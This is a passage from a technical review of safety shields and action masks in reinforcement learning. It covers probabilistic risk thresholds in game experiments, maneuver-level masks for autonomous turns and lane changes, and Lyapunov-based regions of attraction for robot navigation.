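At the first crossing, the 2022 rule allows risks up to 0.02 ÷ 0.5 = 0.04. The 2018 rule requires a chance of staying safe of at least 0.5 × 0.98 = 0.49. Even the worst corridor has a 0.70 chance, so the 2018 rule allows them all. At the second crossing, the 2022 limit is 0.60 ÷ 0.5 = 1.2, which no probability can exceed, so the 2022 rule allows every corridor. The 2018 rule requires a 0.20 chance of staying safe and blocks the last corridor, where the chance is only 0.10. The 2022 rule thus becomes more lenient as the risks grow. If one corridor is perfectly safe, the 2022 rule blocks every corridor that carries any risk. Jansen and colleagues had already adopted this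 rule in 2020, so a value of δ from the 2018 paper does not carry over to the later ones.

Both rules always allow the safest task, because multiplying its valuation by a number no greater than 1 cannot violate either inequality. The agent therefore always has a task to choose, but neither rule limits how dangerous that task may be.

Könighofer and colleagues also describe an absolute threshold, λ, which they use in their later experiments. The shield allows tasks with val(t) ≤ λ or, if there are none, only the safest. This keeps the risk of a single decision at or below λ whenever some task meets the threshold.

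### Why the total risk has no limit

Small risks add up over many decisions. Suppose every crossing offers one corridor with a 1% chance of collision and one with a 2% chance, and the horizon covers only the next corridor. At δ = 0.5, the 2022 rule allows both every time. An agent that always takes the riskier corridor has a 64% chance (1 − 0.98^50) of colliding within 50 crossings. An agent that always takes the safer one still has a 39% chance.

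An absolute threshold has the same problem, even where perfectly safe choices exist. In their 2025 review, Könighofer and colleagues give an example with four successive decisions. At each one, action A is harmless and action B leads to a bad state with probability 0.1. The designer wants a total risk of at most 0.1. The shield allows B at the first decision, because the agent could choose A from then on and stay within the limit. If nothing bad happens, the shield allows B again at the second decision for the same reason, and so on. An agent that picks B every time ends in a bad state with probability 1 − 0.9^4, about 34%. Each valuation is correct for an agent that acts as safely as possible afterwards, but the agent doesn't have to act that way.

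The shield does not account for violations beyond its horizon. If a corridor leads into a trap that closes 17 steps after the crossing, a shield with a horizon of 15 assigns that corridor a risk of zero. When the agent reaches a later crossing where every option is dangerous, the shield can only pick the least dangerous one. A longer horizon reduces this problem but takes more computing time. An infinite horizon is often useless, because over unlimited time the probability of a violation is often 1 whatever the agent does, and errors in the model accumulate. Könighofer and colleagues recommend a horizon longer than the distance between any two neighbouring decision states.

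The Pac-Man results show this blind spot. With one ghost in a small maze, the share of games won during training rose from 4% without a shield to 84% with one. With three ghosts in a larger maze, it rose only from 1% to 7%. With four ghosts, the agent won no games with or without the shield, although the shield improved its average score from −129 to 340. Jansen and colleagues explain that a shield looking ten steps ahead could not stop several ghosts from gradually surrounding Pac-Man. If the agent stops making progress, their shield can also loosen its restrictions by lowering δ until progress resumes.

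They also simulated a warehouse with forklifts, where the main danger was crowding near the exit. They varied the number of shielded crossings, starting with those closest to the exit. The success rate was 16% with none, 31% with two, 59% with four and 71% with eight. Shielding more than eight made little difference. Shielding a few well-chosen places can therefore provide most of the benefit, if the designer knows where the danger is.

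### What happened in Snake

The first Snake experiment used a simple learner whose only input was the distance to the next apple. It earned 10 points for an apple and 50 for a win, and lost 100 for a defeat. The shield looked 15 steps ahead and allowed the agent to enter only the safest corridors. During training, the shielded agent never lost a game through a collision. In 100 games after training, with its shield still on, it won 96, while an agent trained and tested without a shield won 54. The comparison favors the shield, because a learner that perceives only apples cannot learn to avoid another snake.

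The second set of experiments removed this handicap. The agents were neural networks that received the map and the positions of both snakes and the apples, and each trained for 270,000 steps. Some agents trained with a cautious reward, which gave points for apples and none for cutting off the opponent. Others trained with a reckless reward, which gave 100 points for any win and only 10 for an apple, and so encouraged them to move in close and make the other snake crash.

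Könighofer and colleagues trained each type in four ways:

- without a shield;
- with a shield at λ = 0.01;
- with the same shield plus a penalty of 100 points for every choice it blocked;
- with those penalties and a looser shield, at λ = 0.5.

The paper calls a shield that also gives penalties an informed shield. During training, all the shielded agents earned more reward than the unshielded one. For the cautious agent, the looser shield did slightly better than the strict ones, because a snake that avoids every small risk reaches its apples too late.

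The order reversed when the researchers removed the shield. Every 10,000 training steps, they had each agent play 1,000 games without it, and in most of these tests the agents trained under a shield crashed more often than the agent trained without one. The final results for the reckless agent, over 1,000 games in each condition, were as follows.

| Training | Wins without shield | Wins with shield | Average reward without shield | Average reward with shield |
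|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 | 78.13 | 95.97 |
| Shield, λ = 0.01 | 698 | 906 | 39.06 | 93.26 |
| Informed shield, λ = 0.01 | 776 | 919 | 60.28 | 97.50 |
| Informed shield, λ = 0.5 | 741 | 925 | 45.05 | 96.89 |

With the shield on, the avatar lost only when the other snake finished its apples first, never through a collision. The wins in that column differ by at most 19 in 1,000, which could easily be chance. How an agent was trained made little difference with the shield on but a large difference without it.

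As with any mask, the agent gets no feedback on the choices that the shield blocks. An unshielded agent that turns into an occupied corridor loses 100 points and lowers its estimate of that choice's value, but a shielded agent's estimate doesn't change. If that estimate is high, for example because an apple lies that way, the agent will take the corridor once the shield is removed.

Penalties for blocked choices were meant to fill this gap, and partly did. At λ = 0.01, they recovered 78 of the 172 wins that separated the shielded reckless agent from the unshielded one. They also clearly reduced the cautious agent's crashes. The looser informed shield helped less. Könighofer and colleagues suggest that the penalty may come too early for the agent to learn clearly from it, because it falls on a choice that could lead to a crash several moves later rather than on the move that causes the crash.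 The penalty is also the same for every blocked choice. At λ = 0.01, a corridor with a 2% crash risk brings the same penalty as one where a crash is certain, so the agent learns little from the penalty about which dangers are serious.

These are early results from one game, with one opponent and small mazes. The experiments include no primitive-level shield for comparison, so they don't show which level is better for placing a shield. They do confirm, for this game, that a policy trained under a shield may still need it after training.

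### Limiting the total risk

Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) prove in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that no shield can both enforce a limit on total risk and leave unchanged every policy that already respects it.

A coin toss shows why. Heads sends the agent to room 1 and tails to room 2. Each room offers a harmless action and one that certainly causes harm, and the designer accepts a total risk of 0.5. A policy that takes the harmful action in only one room, whichever room it is, meets the limit. A shield that never interferes with such policies must allow the harmful action in both rooms. It therefore also allows a policy that does harm in both, whose risk is 1, because its decision in room 1 can't depend on what the agent would have done in room 2.

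The shield therefore needs an assumption about the runs that did not happen, and Heck and colleagues build several shields on different assumptions. An optimistic shield assumes that the agent would have acted as safely as possible everywhere else. It adds up the risk taken on the current run and, once the total reaches the limit, allows only the safest actions. In the coin example it allows harm in either room, so its guarantee is weak. A pessimistic shield assumes the worst about the other runs and blocks harm in both rooms. It keeps the risk within the limit, but in the experiments it allowed no more than a traditional shield that permits no avoidable risk.

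A better shield fixes in advance where it allows harm, for example in room 1 but never in room 2. Heck and colleagues call such a shield saturated, meaning that it could not allow any further policy without breaking the limit. They have no algorithm that produces one directly, so they start with a safe shield and extend it using records of what the agent did in each situation, either from a log file or during operation. The shield stays within the limit at every stage and gradually becomes less conservative. In their tests it was much more permissive than the other shields with the same guarantee, but it can need very many records.

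These shields must depend on the agent's history, unlike the δ-shields in Pac-Man and Snake. In the review's example with four decisions, an agent that has chosen B once has used up its whole risk allowance, so the shield must block B from then on, even though the first risk turned out well. A limit on total risk requires this, although it can look unreasonable to an observer who sees only the current state.

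Heck and colleagues check each action in the model, so theirs is normally a primitive-level check. Each action in the model could in principle stand for a whole option, provided that the model also records harm that occurs while the option is running. They do not test this use.

In *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall also aim for strict guarantees during and after training. Earlier methods with such guarantees often relied on linear programming, which becomes too slow for large problems. The new shield instead uses a form of value iteration that improves its risk estimates step by step and bounds the remaining error. It too restricts individual actions.

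### Uncertain models and available tools

All these guarantees depend on the probabilities in the model. In Snake, if an opponent turns left more often than expected, every valuation is wrong. One remedy is to give each probability a range and calculate with the least favourable value. Suppose the best estimates of risk are 0.02 for one corridor and 0.03 for another, but the first could be as high as 0.10 and the second at most 0.04. With λ = 0.05, a shield that uses the best estimates allows both corridors, while the cautious one allows only the second. The cautious shield is therefore more restrictive wherever data are scarce. Another remedy is to update the model during operation. Könighofer and colleagues (2020) describe a method by Pranger and others that re-estimates the probabilities and periodically computes a new shield. Both remedies work for options as well as for primitive actions,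 as long as the model describes what happens while an option is running.

If the dynamics are largely unknown, computing the risk of every possible future may be infeasible. A recovery-based shield does something easier and checks whether one particular backup policy could still bring the system to safety. Model predictive shielding, which Könighofer and colleagues discuss as an alternative to their own method, does this for primitive actions. Before each action, it tests whether the backup could reach a lasting safe state within k steps from the state that would follow. If not, the backup takes over. A model learned from data may be good enough for this test if its possible error is known, because it only has to predict what the backup will do. However, the shield rules out any state from which the backup fails, even if another policy would have succeeded. It also replaces the agent's choice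 with the backup's, while the Snake shield lets the agent pick among all the tasks that pass.

Designers no longer have to write all of this themselves, because TEMPEST, a tool from 2021, computes several kinds of probabilistic shield from a model and a safety specification. For their 2025 review, Könighofer and colleagues combined it with a standard learning algorithm that accepts action masks. The agent, a delivery drone, chose one primitive action at a time, and in each cell there was a 5% chance that the wind would push it off course. The shields looked 20 steps ahead and allowed a risk of 0, 0.03 or 0.05. Stricter shields led to fewer crashes, but the two that allowed some risk let the drone learn faster and earn more reward than the zero-risk shield or no shield. Under the zero-risk shield, the drone flew a long detour around the buildings, whereas under the other two it flew between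 them, slightly further from the walls than the unshielded drone did.

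## Masking turns and lane changes before a car begins them

Unlike a snake in a corridor, which can only go forward until the next crossing, a car can still brake in the middle of a turn, and so can the drivers around it. Even so, several research groups have built masks that check a turn or a lane change before it starts. Such a mask predicts where nearby vehicles will be until the manoeuvre ends, and forbids the manoeuvre if the car could come too close to one of them. The manoeuvres are options that last from two to about five seconds, so the mask's reliability depends heavily on how accurate the prediction remains over that time. Some designers assume that every vehicle keeps its current speed, some add a margin for the usual errors of that assumption, and some allow for every motion a vehicle could make. No study described here tests the same driving task with both an option-level and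 a primitive-level check.

### A left turn across traffic

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning on Autonomous Vehicles*, Isele, Nakhaei and Fujimura (2019) trained a car to turn from a standstill at a junction without signs. Every 0.2 seconds, a neural network chooses whether the car waits or goes with an acceleration of 0.5, 1.0 or 1.5 m/s². Waiting is a primitive action because it lasts one time step. Going is a macro-action, or option, because the car keeps the chosen acceleration until it reaches its target speed.

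Before each choice, the program works out which accelerations to mask:

1. It estimates the speed of every detected vehicle from the sensor data and assumes that the vehicle will keep that speed.
2. It draws a region of uncertainty around each predicted position. The region allows 2 metres for detection error and grows with time, along a curve that the researchers fitted to recorded errors of the constant-speed assumption. They aimed for a margin of six standard deviations.
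3. It predicts the car's own path for each of the three accelerations, with smaller regions, since the car's intentions are known.
4. It compares the regions step by step until the turn is complete. If the car's region overlaps another vehicle's at any step, the program masks that acceleration.

The network chooses among the actions that remain after masking. Waiting is always available and serves as the fallback. An approaching vehicle can rule out a gentle start but not a brisk one, because a car that pulls out slowly spends longer in the other vehicle's path.

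### Why checking manoeuvres is cheap

As in Snake, the number of sequences to check grows exponentially when there is a choice at every time step, and in traffic several vehicles choose at once. Three vehicles, including the car itself, with three possible actions each have 27 combinations of actions per step. A five-second turn has 25 steps, so a full search would have to check 27^25 sequences, a number with 36 digits.

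Isele and colleagues assume instead that each vehicle picks one manoeuvre at the start and carries it out. With three possible manoeuvres per vehicle there are again 27 combinations, but the program follows each one only once through the 25 steps, which takes 675 comparisons. The number of comparisons now grows in proportion to the length of the turn, but it still grows exponentially with the number of vehicles. Ten vehicles with three manoeuvres each would give 59,049 combinations. In their experiments they therefore predict only one motion for each vehicle, constant speed. The number of comparisons is then proportional to the number of vehicles times the number of steps.

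The simplified model removes other drivers' ability to react to the turn, because each driver settles on a manoeuvre before it begins. In the full search, a driver could notice the turning car after one second and brake, or speed up to get through first. Isele and colleagues restore some of this freedom through the region of uncertainty, which covers reactions small enough to stay inside it. The mask does not account for larger reactions, and it also forbids some turns that would have gone well because the other driver would have slowed down. The researchers acknowledge that their model ignores many awkward cases an adversarial driver could create, and describe their guarantee as weaker than those of other methods.

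### How likely a vehicle is to leave its region

The guarantee rests on Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution with a finite spread: the chance that a quantity lies k or more standard deviations from its mean is at most 1/k². A normal distribution would give a much smaller number. Isele and colleagues avoid it because they need the largest deviation at any time during the manoeuvre, and a maximum of this kind does not follow a normal distribution even if the error at each moment does. (The standard deviation in the formula must then describe that largest deviation, rather than the spread at one moment.)

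They then halve the bound to 1/(2k²), reasoning that a vehicle further away than predicted does no harm. Halving is correct if errors in the two directions are equally likely. Otherwise, the one-sided form of the inequality gives 1/(1 + k²), which is almost twice as large when k is large.

The last step splits a vehicle's deviation into the driver's deliberate reaction and random noise. In the paper's example, the measured standard deviation is 5 metres, which combines 4 metres from the driver's control and 3 metres from noise (4² + 3² = 5²). The safety margin is three measured standard deviations, or 15 metres. Isele and colleagues assume that drivers want to avoid a crash, so the other driver moves away from the car by two control deviations, or 8 metres. Noise would then have to move the vehicle 15 + 8 = 23 metres for it to leave its region on the dangerous side. That is about 7.7 noise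 deviations (the paper prints 7.6), so the bound on the probability of this is 1/(2 × 7.67²), or about 0.9%.

Isele and colleagues do not calculate what happens if the driver fails to react or moves the wrong way. The second and third rows below are this report's own calculations using their formula.

| The other driver | Distance that noise must cover | In noise deviations | Upper bound on the probability |
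|---|---|---|---|
| moves 8 m away from the car | 23 m | 7.7 | 0.9% |
| does not react | 15 m | 5.0 | 2% |
| moves 8 m towards the car | 7 m | 2.3 | 9% |

The assumption about the driver's reaction changes the bound by a factor of about ten. A driver who has not seen the car, or who accelerates to close the gap, belongs in one of the lower rows. The bounds for several vehicles add up, so the total is 28% for three drivers who all move closer and 2.6% for three who all move away.

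These are upper limits, and the true probabilities may be far smaller. If the noise at a given moment were normally distributed, it would exceed 2.3 standard deviations only about 1% of the time. The target in the experiments was also six standard deviations, rather than the three in the example. That makes the margin 30 metres, so a driver who moves 8 metres closer leaves 22 metres for noise to cover, and the bound returns to about 0.9%. Doubling the margin makes up for dropping the friendly assumption, but the car then has to let more gaps pass.

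### Simulated turns and one real junction

Isele and colleagues trained each network on 20,000 simulated attempts in SUMO, an open-source traffic simulator. The other cars drove at up to 30 miles per hour and followed a standard model of human driving with some random imperfection. One network learned to disturb traffic as little as possible, earning 1 point for a completed turn and losing 0.1 for every time step in which another car braked. A second learned to keep its distance, earning 0.1 × (d − 10) points for a turn, where d was its smallest distance in metres from another car.

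The researchers recorded no collisions during training. If the attempts were independent, 20,000 without a collision would be consistent with a true collision rate of up to about 0.015% per attempt, but this bound applies only to drivers who behave like the simulated ones. The closest approach during training was 4 metres. Early in training, the car often came within 10 metres of another. After about 7,000 iterations, such close passes had largely disappeared and distances around 20 metres had become more common.

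The two networks learned different behaviors within the limits set by the mask. The one that kept its distance aimed for the middle of a gap. In light traffic, it often waited a little after the mask allowed the turn, while in heavy traffic it was more likely to go at the first opportunity. The network that avoided disturbing others left plenty of room in front of an approaching car but sometimes pulled out close behind one that had just passed. Isele and colleagues also tried a simple rule with no learning, which used the same predictions and a fixed extra margin. Widening that margin gave much worse results than either network, because a uniform margin makes the car wait even when the next gap is a long way off.

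Isele and colleagues ended each attempt after 20 seconds but started the clock only when the mask first allowed the car to go, so that a safe turn would always be possible in the time available. A stricter mask could therefore keep the car standing for another minute before the first opening without causing any more timeouts. The reported timeouts mostly reflect the network's choice to keep waiting after that opening, and they are a poor measure of how conservative the mask is.

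After the simulations, the researchers tested the distance-keeping network on a real autonomous car that turned left at a T-junction in Mountain View, California. The car detected traffic with six laser scanners and three radars. The paper does not report the number of turns, distances or failures, so the test shows that the system can run on a real vehicle but gives no estimate of its safety.

### Early masks for lane changes

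A lane change usually takes less time than a turn, but the car has to fit in with vehicles in two lanes. The first masks used simple predictions. In *Lane Change Decision-making through Deep Reinforcement Learning with Rule-based Constraints*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) let a network choose between staying in lane, moving left and moving right on a simulated three-lane highway. A planner drew the path for the chosen manoeuvre, and the program assumed that the cars in the intended lane would hold their speed and stay in their lane. If the predicted distance to any of them fell below a threshold, the program cancelled the lane change and kept the car in its current lane.

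Wang and colleagues introduced this rule to make lane changes absolutely safe, but two of ten test laps still included a collision. A network without the rule-based training had collisions in eight of ten laps. All the methods compared shared the same speed controller and low-level correction, so the difference doesn't measure the effect of the check alone. Ten laps are also too few to estimate a collision rate reliably.

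*Autonomous Driving using Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) addresses a danger that the assumption of constant lanes leaves out. Without a check, 14.5% of training runs ended in a collision, and 3.46% of trials still did after learning had settled. Some of these collisions happened when the learning car moved into an occupied lane, and others when another driver suddenly cut in front of it.

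Their supervisor therefore predicts whether each human driver is about to change lanes. A driver stuck behind a slow vehicle can stay there and lose time, or move over and risk a collision with faster traffic. The model first estimates the driver's perceived chance p of moving over safely. It divides the time until the approaching vehicle would arrive by the time that this driver wants for a comfortable lane change, and caps the result at 1. If the vehicle is 20 metres back and closing at 5 m/s, it would arrive in 4 seconds, so a driver who wants 5 seconds has p = 0.8. The model then calculates the net advantage of changing lanes:

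e = w(p) × q(−u_slow) + (1 − w(p)) × q(u_collide − u_slow).

Here u_slow and u_collide are the utilities of slowing down and of colliding, both negative. The function w describes how people misjudge probabilities, and q exaggerates large differences between utilities to represent anticipated regret. If e is positive, the supervisor predicts a lane change. Chen and colleagues fit the model to individual drivers and report that the supervisor reduced collisions during training to zero by replacing unsafe actions. This prediction is more realistic than assuming that cars stay in their lanes, but the safety check still relies on a single guess about what each driver will do.

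### Allowing for everything other vehicles could do

*Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Lane Changing Using Set-Based Prediction* (Krasowski, Wang and Althoff, 2020) uses a set of possible positions instead of a guess. For each short time interval, its prediction tool calculates all the road another vehicle could occupy, given physical limits and traffic rules such as the ban on reversing on a highway. *Set-based Prediction of Traffic Participants Considering Occlusions and Traffic Rules* (Koschi and Althoff, 2020) describes a set of all acceptable future behaviours and extends the method to vehicles hidden from view. Like the water tank's abstraction, these sets contain no probabilities.

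These areas grow quickly. In two seconds, a car ahead travelling at 30 m/s covers 60 metres at constant speed. If it brakes at 11.5 m/s², the maximum deceleration that Krasowski and colleagues use, it covers 37 metres. The area has to include both positions and everything in between, so it rules out 23 metres of road that a constant-speed prediction would treat as free.

The agent chooses between changing left, changing right and continuing in its lane. For each choice, a planner generates many possible paths, discards those that the car could not physically drive, and selects the best one left. A lane change takes two seconds, and the plan extends to 2.7 seconds. The program then adds full braking to the end of the plan to show that the manoeuvre ends in a state from which the car can remain safe, as the water tank's shield also required. The car never carries out this braking in normal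 driving.

The mask removes every choice whose path crosses an area that another vehicle could occupy. If no choices remain, a verified adaptive cruise control takes over and keeps the car in its lane at a safe distance from the vehicle ahead for as long as necessary.

To test the method, the researchers used about five hours of recorded traffic from six locations on German highways. They replaced one vehicle in each recording with the learning car, whose goal was to reach the original vehicle's final position. Each task lasted about 12 seconds. They trained two kinds of neural network: a simple one that received only the current situation and one with a memory of earlier situations.

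| Training | Test | Goal reached, network with memory | Goal reached, simple network | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mask | No mask | 95.0% | 97.1% | 1.3% and 0.8% |
| Mask | Mask | 87.5% | 75.4% | none |
| No mask | Mask | about 87% | about 87% | none |

The collision figures leave out crashes that the learning car did not cause. Recorded vehicles cannot react, so some of them ran into the back of the car in situations where a real driver would have braked. Krasowski and colleagues also counted violations of a safe following distance, which is

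(v_f² − v_l²) ÷ (2 × 11.5) + 0.32 × v_f,

where v_f and v_l are the speeds of the following and leading vehicles in m/s, and 0.32 seconds is the reaction time. A car at 35 m/s behind one at 30 m/s needs about 25 metres. The masked cars never came closer than this distance. The unmasked ones did, and so did the human drivers in the recordings.

Training took one million steps with the mask and three million without it. But the average step took 5.46 seconds with the mask, compared with 0.112 without it, because the program had to plan and check every possible manoeuvre rather than only the chosen one. In total, training with the mask took about 16 times as much computing time.

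When the researchers switched off the mask after training, the two networks trained with it collided in 23% and 27% of the test scenarios, while those trained without it collided in about 1%. The same dependence on the mask appeared in Snake, though the gap here is much wider, and *Safety-Regulated Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Teacher Guidance* (2026) warns of it for lane changes. The third row of the table suggests that training without the mask and adding it before the car goes on the road can avoid the problem. The resulting policy did as well as the best masked one and never learned to rely on the mask, but this approach requires training in simulation, where crashes do no harm.

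### A mask for heavy trucks

A truck needs more room than a car, accelerates more slowly and takes longer to change lanes. Pathare, Laine and Chehreghani (2026), in *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Tactical Decision Making in Heavy-Duty Vehicles*, trained an agent to drive a simulated 44-tonne truck while balancing safety, driving time and energy costs. The agent can adjust the truck's desired speed or following distance, which takes one second, or start a lane change, which takes four. The mask blocks only lane changes, either because they would take the truck off the road or because the gaps to other vehicles are too small.

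The mask returns to the simple assumption that all vehicles keep their current speeds. What it adds is the timing of a wide vehicle that occupies two lanes for most of the manoeuvre. The lane is 3.2 metres wide and the truck moves sideways at 0.8 m/s. If the truck is 2.5 metres wide, it enters the new lane after (3.2 − 2.5) ÷ (2 × 0.8), or about 0.4 seconds. It leaves the old lane completely after (3.2 + 2.5) ÷ (2 × 0.8), or about 3.6 seconds. A lane change has to meet three conditions:

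- the gap to the vehicle ahead in the old lane is large enough when the truck has left that lane;
- the gap to the vehicle ahead in the new lane is large enough both when the truck enters it and at the end of the manoeuvre;
- the gap to the vehicle behind in the new lane is large enough when the truck enters.

The required gap is

s_min = s₀ + T × v + v × Δv ÷ (2√(a × b)),

where v is the speed of the vehicle at the back of the gap and Δv is how much faster it is than the one in front. The other terms are a minimum distance s₀ at standstill, a time gap T, a maximum acceleration a and a comfortable deceleration b. The formula comes from a standard model of how drivers follow one another, and it demands more room when the gap is closing.

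The third condition is the weakest, because it checks the vehicle behind only at the moment of entry. Over the remaining 3.6 seconds, a car approaching 5 m/s faster than the truck gets another 18 metres closer unless it slows down. The formula's last term leaves some room for this, but no later condition checks whether it is enough. The conditions may also allow gaps that are too small, because Pathare and colleagues measure all distances from front bumper to front bumper, but the published conditions contain no vehicle lengths. Unless s₀ includes them, a measured distance of 22 metres between a 16-metre truck and the car behind it would leave only 6 metres free.

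The experiments show that the mask helps but not how many collisions it prevents. When the researchers trained the agent without it, they found fewer collision-free policies, and those had higher costs. The main results leave out every policy that had a collision, so they give no collision rate for the masked truck. The researchers also tested each policy in only five episodes. A policy with a 10% chance of a collision per episode would get through five without one 59% of the time.

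### When traffic changes after the manoeuvre has begun

In most of these systems, the mask cannot stop a lane change once the car has begun it. Pathare and colleagues' agent makes no new decision until the four seconds are over. Krasowski and colleagues deliberately prevented their agent from abandoning a lane change by allowing it only to continue until the car was nearly centred and straight in the new lane. If another driver accelerates after the check, the prediction used for the truck no longer holds. The set used in the highway case already includes that acceleration, as long as it stays within the assumed limits, so the car can safely carry on. Because the manoeuvre cannot be interrupted, worst-case prediction requires all the necessary space to be available before it starts.

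The follow-up *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Urban Driving using Invariably Safe Braking Sets*, by Krasowski, Zhang and Althoff, does allow the car to abort a manoeuvre. The agent chooses a lane, a direction at the next junction and one of seven accelerations. The program verifies the next 0.4 seconds of the resulting plan together with an emergency manoeuvre that follows it. In the emergency manoeuvre, the car either brakes fully to a standstill or, at a junction, accelerates until it is clear and then brakes.

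Shortly before the 0.4 seconds are up, the program checks whether continuing the lane change is still safe. If it is, the car continues. Otherwise, the car carries out the emergency manoeuvre attached to the previous plan. The program has already verified this manoeuvre, so the car always has a safe way out, provided that the other vehicles stay within their assumed limits. During a lane change, the plan has to be safe with respect to the vehicle ahead in the old lane and all vehicles in the new one, since the car may have to stop between the two lanes.

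| System | Assumption about other vehicles | Period checked | After the manoeuvre starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left turn, Isele and colleagues | constant speed, plus a growing margin | the whole turn | the car keeps the chosen acceleration |
| Highway lane change, Krasowski and colleagues | any motion within physical and legal limits | 2.7 s, then braking | the agent cannot abort |
| Truck lane change, Pathare and colleagues | constant speed | up to 4 s for vehicles ahead, about 0.4 s for the one behind | no new decision for 4 s |
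| Urban driving, Krasowski and colleagues | any motion within physical and legal limits | 0.4 s, then an emergency manoeuvre | a new check about every 0.4 s can abort |

Letting the car abort a manoeuvre should make the shield less conservative, as interruption did in the water tank, but it complicates the check because the way out depends on how far the manoeuvre has gone. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a sense of this complexity by presenting a shield for a simulated three-lane highway as a readable decision tree. The tree is larger because it includes special cases in which the car can move to the right-hand lane and brake in time, or must be able to switch back to the middle. The computation took less than 50 seconds, but the traffic model was much simpler than a real highway.

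### How much safe driving the masks forbid

The highway study measures conservatism most clearly, because Krasowski and colleagues tested the same trained networks with and without the mask. Adding the mask removed collisions in about 1% of scenarios but reduced the share of goals reached from 95.0% and 97.1% to about 87%. The simple network trained with the mask reached only 75.4%, but that figure also includes the mask's effect on learning.

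That loss may understate how restrictive the mask is when a lane change matters. The recordings contain only about one lane change per ten scenarios, so in most scenarios the car could reach its goal by driving straight on. The paper does not report separate results for the scenarios that required a lane change. But some goals may have been reachable only by driving as close to other cars as the original driver did, which the mask is partly meant to prevent. Average speeds were almost the same with and without the mask, and close to those of the human drivers. Krasowski and colleagues found that the car was more cautious than a normal driver mainly in dense traffic, where the areas that other vehicles could occupy leave little free road.

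Masking hindered the agents far more at urban junctions. The follow-up study used recorded traffic from three locations in Aachen, Germany, without pedestrians or cyclists. The researchers trained separate agents with a check on lanes, a check on junctions, both or neither. The table shows the share of test scenarios in which each agent reached its goal, with the share of collisions it caused in brackets.

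| Checks | Bendplatz | Frankenburg | Heckstraße |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.9% (4.1%) | 44.4% (7.2%) | 75.0% (1.4%) |
| Lanes only | 75.8% (1.9%) | 54.6% (4.6%) | 71.2% (2.4%) |
| Junctions only | 43.3% (4.5%) | 30.4% (4.9%) | 51.7% (2.4%) |
| Both | 29.9% (0.0%) | 25.3% (0.0%) | 28.8% (0.0%) |

The lane check alone reduced performance only slightly, and at two of the three locations the agent reached its goal more often with it than without. The junction check caused most of the drop in performance. It keeps the car out of a junction whenever another vehicle could enter the same part of the junction, even if that vehicle must stop, because the check ignores right of way. Krasowski and colleagues excluded a fourth location, a more complex T-junction, because the car mostly stopped there. They expect that including traffic rules would help.

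Isele and colleagues' car did turn at T-junctions, which suggests that a probabilistic margin is less restrictive there. But the junctions, traffic and tasks were different, and they did not count waiting time, so we cannot tell how many safe openings the car missed. *Action Space Reduction Strategies for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) describes the two approaches side by side in its review of earlier work but does not test either. Its own experiments use masks on primitive actions to limit how far the steering can change in one step. These masks are meant to speed up learning and do not use predictions of other vehicles' movements.

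A rough calculation shows how much the result depends on the limits that a designer assumes. Suppose a car needs five seconds to clear a junction, and another vehicle is approaching at 11.2 m/s (25 miles per hour). The following distances are original estimates of how far away that vehicle must be for the mask to allow the turn:

- At constant speed, it travels 56 metres, so that is the minimum.
- With a margin of 15 metres, as in Isele and colleagues' worked example, the minimum is 71 metres. With 30 metres, it is 86.
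- If the vehicle could accelerate at 8 m/s² for the whole five seconds, it would travel 156 metres and end up at 51 m/s, more than 110 miles per hour.
- With the same acceleration but a speed limit of 13.4 m/s (30 miles per hour) that the vehicle obeys, it travels only 67 metres.

A worst-case set can therefore require twice as much room as a probabilistic margin if it ignores the speed limit, or slightly less than the margin if it assumes that drivers obey the limit. With that assumption, the mask does not protect against a driver who breaks the limit. At 20 m/s, that driver would cover 100 metres in the same five seconds.

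## Keeping a robot close enough to a safe path

The driving masks mainly guarded against other vehicles and largely relied on the car moving as expected. A robot that has learned to steer by trial and error is less predictable. The distance between its actual position and its planned path is called the tracking error, and an option-level check that examines only the plan does not account for it.

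### A safe plan that ends in a collision

*HiSaRL* (Xiong, Agarwal and Jagannathan, 2022) uses the example of a sweeping robot that has to reach its charger without hitting walls or cats. A planner searches a map of the room and returns a sequence of subgoals, g₀, g₁ and so on up to the charger, joined by lines that touch no obstacle. A neural network controller then drives the robot to one subgoal after another. Each drive is an option that starts near one subgoal, uses the controller as its policy and ends at the next subgoal, and the planner's search is the option-level check.

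At every step, the controller's reward is how much closer the robot has come to its subgoal. Without discounting, these rewards add up to the starting distance minus the final distance, so a wide curve earns as much as a straight line. Discounting favours quick progress, but the reward still does not depend on the planned line, so the robot may swing away from it and hit a cat that the plan had avoided. The option then fails to execute as modelled, and the water tank's option-level shield also relied on options executing as modelled.

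Better planning alone doesn't keep a robot close to a safe path, because the planner must also account for how far the robot may stray. In *Model-free Neural Lyapunov Control for Safe Robot Navigation*, Xiong, Eappen and colleagues (2022) give the example of a planned U-turn that is too sharp for the car because the planner doesn't account for what the controller can do.

### Regions of attraction

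HiSaRL gets this information from a Lyapunov function, a standard tool for showing that a moving system settles down. Let x be the robot's state relative to its current subgoal. A Lyapunov function V assigns a number to each x and meets three conditions:

- V(0) = 0 at the subgoal;
- V(x) > 0 everywhere else;
- V(xₜ₊₁) − V(xₜ) < 0, so V falls at every step while the controller heads for the subgoal.

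For a constant C, the set of states with V(x) < C is called a region of attraction, and the subgoal at its centre is its sink. A robot that starts in this set never leaves it, because V can only fall. As *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (2017) explains, the method checks a condition on single steps instead of working out where the system eventually ends up, which is difficult.

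For a robot that moves closer to its subgoal at every step, the squared distance to the subgoal is a valid V. With C = 400 cm², the region is a circle of radius 20 cm. A robot with momentum may overshoot, so its distance can grow briefly even as it settles. V then has to include speed as well as position, and total energy is often a good choice for simple mechanical systems.

Nobody has a formula for V when the robot's dynamics are unknown, so Xiong and colleagues train a second neural network to supply one. They record transitions, meaning pairs of successive states, while the trained controller drives. The training aims at V(0) = 0 and at

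V(xₜ) × (V(xₜ) − V(xₜ₊₁)) = ‖xₜ‖²,

which makes V fall wherever it is positive and the robot is away from the subgoal. (The published formula has the opposite sign, which would make V rise, so it is presumably a misprint.)

### How the planner and the robot use the regions

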